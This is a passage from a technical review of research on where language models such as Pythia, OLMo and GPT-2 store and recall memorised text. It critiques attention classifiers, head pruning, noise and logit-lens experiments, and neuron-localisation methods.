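Dentan and colleagues looked inside the model for differences between the classes. For a passage of 64 tokens, each attention head produces a 64-by-64 table of how strongly each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. Pythia 12B has 36 layers with 40 heads each, so one passage gives 1,440 tables. They reduced these to one per layer by taking the maximum or the average over the heads.

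They then trained convolutional neural networks to name the class of a passage from its attention tables. These networks are common in image recognition because they can find the same local pattern anywhere in a picture. This suits attention tables, where a repeated phrase produces a diagonal stripe whose position depends on where the phrase occurs. They trained on 4,000 passages per class, tested on 2,000, and repeated this for three sizes of Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters) and eight versions of the classifier. They reasoned that if two classes depend on different mechanisms, the classifier should be able to distinguish them.

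Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines two figures for each class. One is the precision $P$, the share of passages given that label that really belong to the class. The other is the sensitivity $S$, the share of the class's passages that get the right label. (Statisticians usually call this "recall", a confusing name here.)

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

The researchers ranked each way of sorting the passages by the F1 score of its worst class. When they used Prashanth and colleagues' three classes plus unmemorised text, the worst class was recollect, with an F1 of 64.7. According to the confusion counts in Dentan and colleagues' published version, the classifier labelled 67% of recollected passages correctly, but mistook 18% for reconstructed text and 9% for recited text.

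The best of the 54 groupings tested had a minimum F1 of 89.0 and only three classes: unmemorised, guessed and recalled. A memorised passage counts as guessed if it repeats a pattern, counts upwards, or has a continuation that largely overlaps with its prefix. The overlap is large enough if it scores at least 0.5 on either of two ROUGE measures, one based on the longest sequence of words that both parts share in the same order, and the other on shared three-word phrases. All other memorised passages count as recalled.

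In one of their examples, a list of software file paths that differ in only a word or two previously counted as recollected because it had five copies and no simple counting pattern. Under the new rule, it counts as guessed. A news article about the Germanwings crash, with 783 copies, counts as recalled.

### Four classes against three

Comparing 89.0 with 64.7 is unfair because sorting passages into three classes is easier than sorting them into four. Dentan and colleagues partly adjusted for this by rescaling the scores so that 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. On that scale, their grouping scores 83.6 and the best four-class grouping scores 63.7. The earlier classes score about 53.

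Rescaling corrects for lucky guesses but not for the extra boundary between classes. In the four-class test, 32% of the classifier's errors came from confusing recited text with recollected text. Merging these two classes would remove those errors without improving how the classifier uses attention.

The paper's supplement has a better comparison, in which every grouping has three classes: unmemorised text, memorised text that fits the rule below, and all other memorised text.

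| Rule for the separate class | Minimum F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed (pattern or overlap) | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| Reconstructed (pattern only) | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Recited (more than 5 copies) | 80.8 | 85.1 |
| Source code | 75.6 | 81.3 |

With the same number of classes, the new rule beats the old pattern rule by only 1.3 points on the worst class and does slightly worse on average. Most of the increase from 64.7 to 89.0 therefore comes from dropping the distinction between often and rarely repeated text.

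Dentan and colleagues conclude from the same results that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion, which agrees with the experiments on inserted passages. They also conclude that repetition in the training data doesn't create a distinct mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The classifier had a minimum F1 of 80.8, far above the chance level of 33, when separating passages with more than five copies from other memorised passages and from unmemorised text. If successful classification is evidence of a separate mechanism, so is this result. A more likely explanation is that often-repeated passages are a different sort of text, with more boilerplate, and that attention reflects this. However, the same explanation could then apply to guessed and recalled text.

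### What the guessed label captures

The classifier's success on guessed text follows partly from how the researchers define the label. They label a passage as guessed when its second half repeats much of its first half. Attention heads often attend to an earlier copy of a phrase, which produces the diagonal stripes, so a classifier can recover the label by recognising repetition. The result shows that repeated text looks different in attention tables, but not that the model guessed the continuation. Equally repetitive passages that the model hasn't memorised would be a useful control, since they should produce similar stripes.

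The rule also misses guesses that don't overlap with the prefix. If a prefix lists the months from January to June, most models can supply the rest, but those names don't appear in the prefix. Unless the rest of the text repeats, the rule counts the passage as recalled. Conversely, if half of a song's verse repeats the previous verse, the rule may count the whole verse as guessed, even though the model has to recall the other half. Comparing the model with one that never saw the text, as Huang and colleagues did, separates recall from guessing more directly.

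### Guessed text in lower layers, recalled text in upper ones

To find out which layers the classifier relied on, Dentan and colleagues worked backwards from its decisions:

1. For each passage, they computed how changes in each attention weight could increase the classifier's score for the correct class. They ignored negative influences.
2. They subtracted the average influence on the scores for the other classes, which removes features that all classes share.
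3. They multiplied the result by the attention weight itself, so that only connections the model actually used would count.
4. They took the strongest value over the heads and averaged over all passages in the class.

In Pythia 12B, the result for guessed text peaked at layer 6 of 36. In layers 6 to 9, it showed diagonal stripes where tokens attended to matching text in the prefix. For recalled text, the result peaked in the last layer. The strongest region there lay just below the main diagonal, so each token attended to the few tokens directly before it. Layers 31 to 35 looked similar. For unmemorised text, the middle layers mattered most.

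Dentan and colleagues suggest that during recall, the upper layers use these nearby tokens to fill the gaps between the tokens that a trigger in the prefix supplies. The same pattern could arise if the last few recited words are themselves the cue. A model that has just produced "number four, Privet" may need little else to produce "Drive".

The method explains the classifier's output, not Pythia's. A feature can identify a class without affecting what Pythia produces. Frequent line breaks, for example, draw strong attention and may help identify a web form, but this doesn't mean Pythia recites the form because of them. One would also expect the last layer to show the clearest signs of recall wherever recall forms, because the attention there depends on hidden states that have already passed through 35 layers. If a model recognises a passage at layer 15, that may change every later layer.

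The researchers acknowledge that their localisation is indirect and suggest combining it with ablations. They also left out the MLP blocks, which is an important gap because *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* found that Pythia 160M could learn long recitations with its attention weights frozen.

### Does the split reconcile the earlier findings?

Dentan and colleagues argue that studies of memorisation disagree about which layers are involved because they mixed guessed text with recalled text. In their view, the GPT-Neo experiments that found a rare-token head in a low layer mostly dealt with guessed text, while Menta and colleagues interrupted recall by bypassing attention in the upper layers. Dentan and colleagues report that 54% of the passages in the GPT-Neo study were code, which has a regular syntax.

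Code and guessed text are not the same, however. When Dentan and colleagues treated code as its own class, it did much worse than the guessed class, with a minimum F1 of 75.6. Code can be regular in form and still contain names and values that the model must recall. The other 46% of the passages also need an explanation. One could test the argument by applying the guessed rule to the GPT-Neo passages and repeating the gradient and attention measurements for each group.

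Huang and colleagues' cross-model patching is a more serious obstacle. Even though they excluded guessed tokens, the blocks whose effect depended most on newly learned weights were in the lowest five of Pythia 160M's 12 layers. This is evidence that lower layers matter for recalled text too, at least for storing it.

The bypass results don't settle the question either, because Menta and colleagues didn't separate guessed passages from recalled ones. If the proposed split is right, bypassing attention near the output should stop the model from reproducing recalled passages much more often than guessed ones. The opposite test, bypassing attention in the lower layers, is harder because it breaks the whole model.

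Distinguishing formation from expression is another way to reconcile the studies. Lower and middle layers could use stored information to make a memorised token the top prediction, and attention in the upper layers could help keep it there. Both regions could then matter for the same passage, whereas dividing text into guessed and recalled assigns each region mainly to one kind of passage. Guessed text may well depend more on lower layers, since copying a repeated phrase is a simple operation, but this can't explain all the lower-layer findings.

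### Pruning heads that seem redundant

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed individual heads from Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL instead of bypassing whole layers. To decide which heads were redundant, they gave each head a switch and left all the model's weights unchanged. They then trained the switches to minimise:

$$\max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}\big) + \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma(\alpha_{\ell,h})$$

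The first term penalises any increase in the model's loss on a benchmark. The second adds a small penalty for every head that stays on. Here $\alpha_{\ell,h}$ is the setting for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A head switches off when this number falls to 0.5 or below. With $\lambda$ at 0.0001, a head is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the loss by roughly that much. "Redundant" therefore means that the model can do without the head on one particular benchmark, once the other pruned heads have also been removed.

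The researchers did this separately for the benchmarks WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. They measured performance on text they had not used to train the switches. They measured memorisation by counting exact reproductions, using prefixes and continuations of 16, 32 and 50 tokens. Each Pythia test set had 20,000 memorised sequences. The GPT-2 XL sets had between 4,800 and 5,590, taken from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The table shows the share of memorised sequences that the models still reproduced after pruning.

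| Model | Benchmark | Heads removed | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 5.6% | 8.5% | 23.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 23.6% | 14.4% | 23.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 21.1% | 17.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 23.9% | 20.5% | 45.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 40.5% | 35.0% | 52.1% |
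| Pythia 6.9B | LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 42.5% | 36.1% | 55.5% |

Survival rates may be higher at 50 tokens because the texts differ, not because a longer prefix protects a recitation. GPT-2 XL had a different set of sequences at each length, and a text that passes the 50-token test is probably more firmly memorised to begin with.

Pruning did almost no harm to performance on the benchmark used to choose the heads. WikiText perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16 in GPT-2 XL, from 7.56 to 7.32 in Pythia 2.8B and from 6.90 to 6.73 in Pythia 6.9B. LAMBADA accuracy rose slightly in GPT-2 XL (61.3% to 61.5%) and Pythia 2.8B (74.9% to 75.4%), and fell slightly in Pythia 6.9B (78.1% to 77.6%).

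The study doesn't report performance on the other benchmark, so the models may have lost abilities that this test misses. A head that matters only for code will look redundant when tested on Wikipedia articles. Much of the text that Pythia memorises is code or boilerplate, so some recitations may have failed because the model had become worse at that kind of text in general. Measuring perplexity on unmemorised text from the same sources would show how much of the effect comes from this general decline.

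### Random heads work almost as well

For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five random choices. Recitation fell by a similar amount. In the LAMBADA test with 32 tokens, Pythia 2.8B still recited 36.6% of sequences after random pruning, compared with 35.0% after selective pruning. For Pythia 6.9B, the figures were 37.5% and 36.1%.

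Random pruning cut LAMBADA accuracy to 36.2% in Pythia 2.8B and 41.0% in Pythia 6.9B, and removing 729 random heads from GPT-2 XL raised its WikiText perplexity from 10.08 to 146.82. The choice of heads therefore mattered a lot for ordinary prediction but surprisingly little for recitation, which seems to need many heads working together. The comparison is less reliable for GPT-2 XL because its random-pruning counts are identical in both tests (140, 330 and 910 sequences), even though one test removed 729 heads and the other 558. At least one set of figures is probably a mistake.

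The paper gives the number of heads each model lost but not their layers, so its results can't support or contradict the special role of the upper layers. Even knowing the layers would leave some doubt, because pruning also changed the remaining heads. Their attention became more diffuse, with average entropy on memorised text rising from 2.08 to 3.65 in Pythia 2.8B. Removing a head in layer 5, for example, may stop a recitation by disturbing the inputs to heads in layer 25.

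### Sharp attention and confident predictions

The researchers suggest that memorised text makes many heads focus sharply on the same tokens, and that their combined signal pushes the model towards the memorised continuation. Before pruning, heads in Pythia 2.8B put more than 95% of their attention on a single position 1.4 times as often for memorised sequences as for unmemorised ones. In GPT-2 XL the ratio was 1.76. Pruning reduced these ratios to 1.22 and 1.32 respectively.

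It also reduced the lead of the model's top prediction over the second. In Pythia 2.8B, the average lead fell from 8.79 to 3.60 logits for memorised text, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 for unmemorised text. GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern. The researchers read this as a selective effect on recitation rather than a general loss of confidence, though they say the evidence is only correlational.

The generation loop could produce the same numbers, because the averages cover every generated position, including those after the model has left the memorised passage and is writing ordinary text. If the lead stayed at 8.79 for a quarter of the positions and was 1.86 at the rest, the average would be about 3.6. Pruning would then only have made the model leave the passage sooner, perhaps because of a single weakly predicted token, without weakening its confidence while it was reciting. Measuring the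 lead with the true text supplied at every step would show whether pruning weakens the whole recitation or breaks it at a few vulnerable points.

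## Twenty models from six families: noise, layer readouts and head removal

Most of the experiments so far used a single model or family, so it is hard to tell which results hold for transformers in general. Chen, Han and Miyao's 2026 comparison applied the same measurements to 20 models with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters: six Pythia models, two from OLMo 1, four from OLMo 2, two from OLMo 3, and three each from OpenLLaMA and StarCoder. OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama, has up to 40 layers, and StarCoder, a family of models trained on source code, has up to 42. All prefixes and continuations were 32 tokens long.

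The models have memorised different kinds of text, so a difference between two families may come from the text rather than from the way the models recall it. Of the memorised sequences that Chen and colleagues collected for Pythia 12B, 79% came from GitHub. For OLMo 2 13B, the largest source was a collection of instruction tasks (25%), followed by code (21%) and mathematics (15%).

### Adding noise to the residual stream

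In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the residual stream and let the rest of the model run as usual. Each number in the hidden state shifts by a random amount, and the typical shift is proportional to the size of the stream:

$$h' = h + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\,(r s)^2 I\big)$$

Here $s$ is the size of the stream and $r$ is the noise factor. With a size of 2 and a factor of 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.6, so about two-thirds of the numbers move by less than 0.6.

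How strong this noise is depends on what "size" means. If it means the typical size of one number in the hidden state, the noise vector is 30% as long as the state. But the paper refers to the norm, which normally means the length of the whole vector. On that reading, a state of length 2 with 4,096 numbers would get noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, making the noise vector about 38 long, or 19 times the length of the state. The same factor would also add more noise relative to the state in wider models. It's safer to treat the factors as a ranking from weaker to stronger noise than as percentages.

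Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of the attention heads and MLP blocks in runs with and without noise. For both memorised and unmemorised text, the similarity between runs fell in the lower layers and partly recovered in the upper ones. In the MLP blocks, the similarity was higher for memorised text at first, but it recovered less and ended up lower than for unmemorised text. They conclude that the models have a general ability to correct errors, and that exact recall relies on more sensitive pathways, which may include components specific to memorisation.

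### Recovery without memory

Other experiments support the first half of that conclusion. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the hidden state at layer 2 of six models from other families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while the models read short passages of ordinary web text. Small rotations had little effect on the second-to-last layer. Directions that correspond to a concept, such as gender or wealth, had a larger effect than random ones. Gaussian noise has a random direction, so models tolerate it relatively well, and this tolerance does not depend on the text being memorised.

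Some of the recovery may occur because later layers lengthen the original signal, which makes the noise relatively smaller without correcting it. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and the noise adds a component of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity with the clean state is then 0.89. If later layers extend the original component to 50 and leave the noise unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.995.

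Dilution alone can't explain the return towards 1.0 in every model. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar return after researchers added a fixed vector to the stream, but the disturbance's component along that vector also shrank from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues measured only similarity, so their curves can't distinguish correction from dilution.

Memorised text may recover less because its hidden states have a larger specific component near the output, where the model is about to make a confident and unusual prediction. This explanation requires no special pathway. In the earlier example of anisotropy, two unrelated texts had a similarity of 0.9 because their hidden states combined a shared component of length 3 with a specific one of length 1. If noise replaced the specific component with an unrelated one of the same length, the clean and noisy states would also have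 a similarity of 0.9. If the specific component had length 2, the similarity would fall to 9/13, or 0.69, even though the noise had destroyed the same share of the specific information.

### Robust to a wrong token, sensitive to noise

Noise in the residual stream can disturb the whole prefix, whereas Stoehr and colleagues replaced one prefix token and left the rest intact. This difference may explain why the noise results seem to contradict their finding that memorised text withstands such a replacement better than other text does.

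Intact tokens help models recover from corrupted ones. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) found that in the lowest layers, the corrupted positions had the largest effect on the outcome. By layers 3 to 4, the clean positions had the largest effect, and near the output nearly all the effect was at the position that makes the prediction. If a passage has several redundant cues, a model could easily still recall it after losing any one of them, but recall it less well when all of them become slightly less distinct.

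The tests also measure different things, since Stoehr and colleagues looked at the generated text and the similarity curves describe internal states. A hidden state can change a lot without changing the output if the top token has a large enough lead. Given the average leads that *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports for Pythia 2.8B, a disturbance that reduced the lead by 3 logits would change the typical unmemorised prediction but not the typical memorised one.

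The choice of baseline can even reverse the result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, altered prefixes in Pythia and scored the output by how many two-token sequences it shared with the true continuation. When they replaced 30 of the 32 prefix tokens in the 12B model, the score fell by 0.6 for memorised text and by only 0.01 for unmemorised text. They describe memorised text as more fragile, but unmemorised text scores close to zero even with the original prefix, so its score can barely fall. Two original tokens also leave the model very little to recall from. Stoehr and colleagues avoided the baseline problem by comparing unmemorised text with the model's own original output.

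### Which recitations survive

Robustness to noise varied greatly between families. In OLMo 1 7B, the rate of full or nearly full recitation fell from nearly 0.1 to 0.001. In OLMo 2 32B, the strongest noise had very little effect. Larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

The surviving text also changed in some models. The table shows how much of it belonged to sources that Chen and colleagues class as "structural", mostly code and mathematics:

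| Model | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 74.4% | 79.6% | 91.1% |
| OLMo 1 7B | 51.3% | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 39.8% | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 44.4% | 44.5% | 44.6% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that more capable models memorise prose through its meaning, which makes the prose as robust as code. The flat rows are weak evidence for this, because if the noise barely affects recitation, the mixture of surviving texts can't change much, however the model memorised them.

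The changes in Pythia and OLMo 1 are more informative. Much code follows from its own prefix, so a model that has lost some detail can still predict the next line, while a sentence from a news report is harder to predict from its prefix. Noise would then tend to remove recalled text and leave guessed text. The categories are too loose to show this clearly. For Pythia, the structural group includes the Enron emails, and the free-text group includes a collection of mathematics problems.

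Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between families partly to the size of the residual stream. It is largest in StarCoder and Pythia, so those models receive the most noise in absolute terms, and smallest in OpenLLaMA, the most robust family. Absolute size can't be the full explanation, because transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it. The effect of the noise depends on how large the noisy stream is compared with what later layers add, since large additions dilute the noise. A robust model may therefore have small initial hidden states and large contributions from later layers, without storing its memories any more securely.

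### The late jump in probability

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of all 20 models. For both memorised and unmemorised text, the probability of the token rose slowly through the lower layers and then jumped in the upper ones. In the upper layers, the probability was much higher for memorised tokens, often by more than 0.5, and these tokens became highly predictable some way before the last layer.

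In GPT-2, Haviv and colleagues had seen the late rise clearly for memorised idioms but only faintly for other text, and called it confidence boosting. The larger comparison shows that the rise isn't specific to memorised text. This agrees with research on ordinary prediction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work that divided a model's depth into four phases, the last of which suppresses irrelevant features to finalise the prediction.

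It is tempting to conclude that memory makes its difference in the upper layers, because that is where the two curves separate. But, as with the idiom curves, probability hides differences at the low end of the scale. Suppose that the memorised token is ahead of the unmemorised one by the same amount, 3 units of log-odds, at every layer:

| Depth | Log-odds, memorised | Log-odds, unmemorised | Probabilities | Gap |
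|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower layer | −8 | −11 | 0.03% and 0.002% | 0.03 points |
| Upper layer | 2.2 | −0.8 | 90% and 31% | 59 points |

On an ordinary plot, the curves would overlap for most of the model and then split, even though the memorised token's advantage had not changed. A plot of log-odds or rank would show how early the token gains its lead. The probability curves show where recall is expressed, but little about where it forms.

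The logit lens adds its own distortion. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared it with the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. After the seventh layer, the logit lens gave the correct next token 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. Their accuracy matched only at the last layer, at 39.0%. Accuracy still rose mostly in the second half of the model with the tuned lens, so the late rise is not just an artefact of the logit lens. Individual tokens varied widely around the average. "Lincoln" ranked first after "Abraham" from the first layer on, while a word in a statement about the speed of light ranked first only in the last layer.

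The distortion probably differs between families, as it does between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. A later jump in one family may mean that the model forms its prediction later, or just that its intermediate states are harder to read with the output layer. The shape shared by all the families is therefore more reliable than the differences between them.

### Removing heads one at a time

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for attention heads that matter for recitation. They disabled one head, regenerated the continuation, and repeated this for every head in 18 of the models. Pythia 12B has 1,440 heads, so each memorised sequence needed 1,440 new continuations. They used up to 10,000 sequences from each domain, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, for models with up to 7 billion parameters, and up to 2,500 for larger models.

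A head's importance is the share of generated tokens that change without it:

$$I_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[y_k^{(-h)} \neq y_k\big]$$

Here $y_k$ is the original token at position $k$ and $y_k^{(-h)}$ is the token generated without head $h$. If 8 of 32 tokens change, the importance is 0.25. The formula printed in the paper counts the tokens that stay the same, which would give the most important heads the lowest scores. This appears to be a slip, because in the appendix Chen and colleagues explain a score of 0.15 in OLMo 1 1B as 15% of the output tokens changing.

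The score depends on whether a recitation goes wrong and how early, because an error at the first token can change all 32 tokens, while an error at the last changes only one.

For each domain, the researchers took the 20% of heads with the highest scores and compared these sets using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 20% have an index of about 11.1%. The table gives the average index for pairs of sequences from the same domain and for pairs of different domains. It also gives the number of heads shared by all domains, converted from percentages.

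| Model | Same domain | Different domains | Heads important in every domain | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 58.0% | 46.2% | 2 of 128 | 17 |
| Pythia 12B | 67.6% | 15.0% | 0 of 1,440 | 17 |
| OLMo 1 7B | 80.0% | 24.4% | 10 of 1,024 | 19 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 57.7% | 52.1% | 12 of 256 | 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 91.2% | 20.8% | 80 of 2,560 | 12 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 96.6% | 22.5% | 35 of 2,560 | 48 |
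| OpenLLaMA 13B | 83.9% | 17.7% | 7 of 1,600 | 6 |
| StarCoder 1B | 94.8% | 18.4% | 1 of 384 | 21 |
| StarCoder 7B | 96.8% | 13.6% | 0 of 1,344 | 21 |

In OLMo 3 32B, an index of 22.5% means that two domains share about 37% of their top heads, compared with 20% by chance. About 1.4% of the model's heads are important in all 48 domains. Chen and colleagues interpret the high overlap within domains as a sign that larger models concentrate each domain's memories in dedicated heads. They consider the heads shared by every domain crucial for memorisation itself.

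### How ties could inflate the overlap

The within-domain figures look suspiciously high. A 32-token continuation allows only 33 different scores, from 0 to 32 changed tokens, for ranking the 2,560 heads in OLMo 3 32B. Removing any one head probably leaves most recitations unchanged, so the top 20% of heads, 512 in this model, would consist largely of heads tied at zero.

If the sorting program keeps tied heads in their original order, it fills most of the 512 places with the same heads for every sequence. If 10 heads affect one sequence, 10 others affect another, and the same tied heads fill the remaining 502 places for each, the Jaccard index is 502/522, or 96.2%, even though no head affects both sequences.

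Ties would also explain why the overlap tends to rise with model size. Removing a first-layer head changes about 15% of the tokens in OLMo 1 1B but only 5% in OLMo 1 7B, so larger models should have more ties. Scores for a whole domain combine many sequences and have fewer ties, which fits the much lower overlap between domains. Breaking ties at random or counting only heads whose removal changes at least one token would avoid the problem. Without one of these precautions, the 96.6% overlap is poor evidence for dedicated heads.

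The count of 80 heads in OLMo 2 32B is also suspicious, because it equals the number of heads in two of the model's layers and is the same whether a head has to be important in more than 70% of domains or in all of them. Every head in two layers may matter in every domain, but the count could equally be a by-product of the ranking.

The claim that overlap between domains shrinks as models grow rests mainly on the smallest models. Overlap falls sharply from Pythia 1B to 2.8B (46.2% to 17.0%) and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B (52.1% to 22.0%), but hardly changes after that. OpenLLaMA's overlap stays between 17% and 18% at all three sizes, and OLMo 3's is 22.5% at both 7B and 32B.

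### Are the shared heads specific to memory?

The test covered only memorised text, so it can't show that a shared head is involved in memory. A head that helps the model keep track of word order or find the previous token would be important in every domain, on any text. The heads would also need to be ranked on unmemorised text.

Eichin and colleagues did include control text when they removed single heads from Pythia. They found one vital head in the 1B model and no counterpart in larger models, but that head also mattered for the control text. They also measured how far training on one memorised sequence pushes the weights in a direction that helps another. In the attention layers, this shared effect peaked higher up in the larger models than in the smaller ones. They suggest that larger models have several copies of the mechanism, which would make each head less critical.

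Pythia 12B has no head that is important in every domain, but two of its heads are important in all but one (more than 90%). That domain may have had very little text. Of the 10,647 memorised sequences in the paper's breakdown for this model, 8,380 are from GitHub, while PubMed Abstracts, PhilPapers and Ubuntu chat logs supply one each. Unless the head test used a larger pool, the "important heads" for some domains are based on 32 tokens of one passage.

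StarCoder 7B is the better counterexample to the idea that reciting requires a set of universal memorisation heads. Chen and colleagues counted 524,708 memorised sequences for it, yet none of its heads is important in even 70% of its 21 programming languages. The absence of universal heads is more surprising because its domains are arguably more alike than Pythia's.

### Layer profiles and family resemblance

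The researchers compared where the shared heads are in Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, which have similar numbers of layers. In both models, most of the shared heads are in the lower-middle layers. Their number then declines steadily in Pythia, whereas OLMo 2 has another group in the upper-middle layers. Pythia 12B has no heads that matter in every domain, so the Pythia heads in this comparison can't be of that kind.

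They also averaged the importance of the heads in each layer and adjusted the profiles for the number of layers to compare models of different depths. Profiles within a family were very similar, with an average similarity of almost 0.9 in Pythia. The OLMo generations also resembled one another, and StarCoder was furthest from the rest. In Pythia, importance falls from the lower layers to the upper ones at every size from 1B to 12B. In OLMo 1, it falls and then rises again around the middle. StarCoder's profiles are jagged. The families have little in common beyond generally high importance in the first layers.

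A change near the input affects every later layer, whatever the text, so high importance there doesn't show that the first layers retrieve the passage. The differences between models in later layers are a good reason not to assume that a layer number found in Pythia applies to OLMo, even when it is expressed as a proportion of depth.

Chen and colleagues attribute the family profiles to the training recipe (the architecture, data and training algorithm). Their comparison can't separate these factors, and it doesn't account for the test text, which also differed between families. StarCoder's models recited code in 21 languages, while OLMo 3's also recited web pages on food, travel and politics. StarCoder also has an unusual attention design: all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Chen and colleagues replaced each removed head with the average of the other heads, which may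 be a closer substitute when they all use the same values. Many models have probably memorised the same software licences and Bible verses, so a test on those would at least hold the text constant.

### Two stages or three?

Chen and colleagues derive the hypothesis introduced earlier from the three experiments. They propose that lower layers establish the features and routing for exact recall, and that upper layers turn the prepared information into output probabilities.

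The claim that the upper layers express recall is well supported as a description of prediction in general. The late jump in probability occurs in every family and for both kinds of text, so a model doesn't need a separate mechanism to express recall. The claim that recall forms in the lower layers has weaker support. Noise that enters near the input will disrupt those layers first, whatever they do. The probability curves are almost flat there, and the high head scores need not reflect memory. All three results are compatible with recall forming in the lower layers, but none shows that it does.

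The paper's more detailed account also fits poorly with a simple division into two. In that account, shared heads in the lower-middle layers begin a general retrieval, specialised heads in deeper layers add domain-specific information, and the last layers reinforce the result. If the model needs this domain-specific information to rank the right token first, recall is still forming in the middle of the model or above it. That reading would fit both OLMo 2's second group of shared heads and the damage that Menta and colleagues caused by bypassing attention in the upper layers.

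Combining the noise test with activation patching could decide between these versions. A researcher would add noise until recitation fails, then copy in the clean hidden states one layer at a time. If copying them at layer 10 restored the passage, that would show only that the later layers can produce it from those states. The logit lens could then show whether the memorised token already ranked first in the clean states, or whether the later layers still had to retrieve it.

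## Which weights hold a memorised passage

Patching, noise and layer readouts work on temporary hidden states, but a memorised passage is stored in the weights. Researchers usually look for those weights by scoring how much a recitation depends on each one, but they rarely know which weights actually store the passage, so they can't check the scores. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, devised two tests for such methods, including one where the correct weights are known.

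### Planting a sentence in known neurons

Both tests concern neurons in the MLP blocks. A block multiplies each of its fixed vectors by a number that depends on the input, then adds up the results. A neuron is one of these vectors together with its number.

For the first test, Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences about things that became known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, which were too recent for the models' training data. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of a model's neurons at random and trained only those neurons' vectors until the model could produce the sentence from its first token. They used a fresh copy of the model each time, then tried to find the planted neurons with five methods:

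- **Zero-out** removes each neuron in turn and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises.
- **Activations** ranks neurons by the size of their contributions.
- **Integrated gradients** adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation grows from zero to its actual value.
- **Slimming** learns a mask over all the neurons at once, keeping the loss on the sentence low while turning down as many neurons as possible.
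- **Hard Concrete** does the same but pushes each mask value towards fully on or fully off.

The second test used passages that the models had memorised in their original training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 for each Pythia model, each with a 32-token prefix and a 48-token continuation. For each passage, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that a method ranked highest in every layer except the first. They then measured next-token accuracy on that passage and on the other memorised passages, supplying the true preceding tokens at every step.

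The table shows results for Pythia 6.9B, on which zero-out was not run. For the first column, each sentence was planted in 0.1% of the neurons, and each method could select 0.1% of them. The other columns show the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.5% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
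| Integrated gradients | 29.3% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 34.0% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All the methods did far better than chance, and the two that learn a mask did best. Those two consider many neurons together, whereas the others score each neuron separately.

But each method selected about as many neurons as the researchers had changed to store the new sentence, so more than half of Hard Concrete's selections were wrong. The wrongly selected neurons hadn't changed, so they can't store the sentence. Some were probably selected by mistake, but others may be neurons that the model already used for ordinary text and also needs to produce this sentence.

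The test also shows that a sentence does little to determine where a model can store it. In GPT-2 XL, random sets of about 307 neurons, or 0.1% of the total, were enough to hold a sentence. But planted sentences may be unusually easy to find. Boglioni and colleagues, who later planted personal details in OLMo, point out that Chang and colleagues trained the chosen neurons without mixing in ordinary text.

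### Removing one passage damages others

In the deletion test, removing the neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the other memorised passages by 14.7 points, or about seven of their 48 tokens. The damage was uneven, at least in GPT-2 XL. Removing the neurons for one mailing address damaged recall of other addresses, and there were similar links between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are too crude to isolate one passage or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. Removing the neurons selected by integrated gradients did less damage to other passages, but it also left more of the target passage intact.

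Every method had to select the same share of neurons in each layer, so the main results can't show which layers matter. In a separate comparison in GPT-2 XL, Chang and colleagues used the integrated-gradients scores to remove about 300 neurons, either spread over 47 layers or all from one layer. Spreading the removal damaged recall of the target passage more than concentrating it in any single layer except layer 1, and removing neurons from layer 1 also badly damaged recall of other passages. This is fairly good evidence that no single MLP block holds most of a passage, though the study left out attention.

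### Why a memory can look flat

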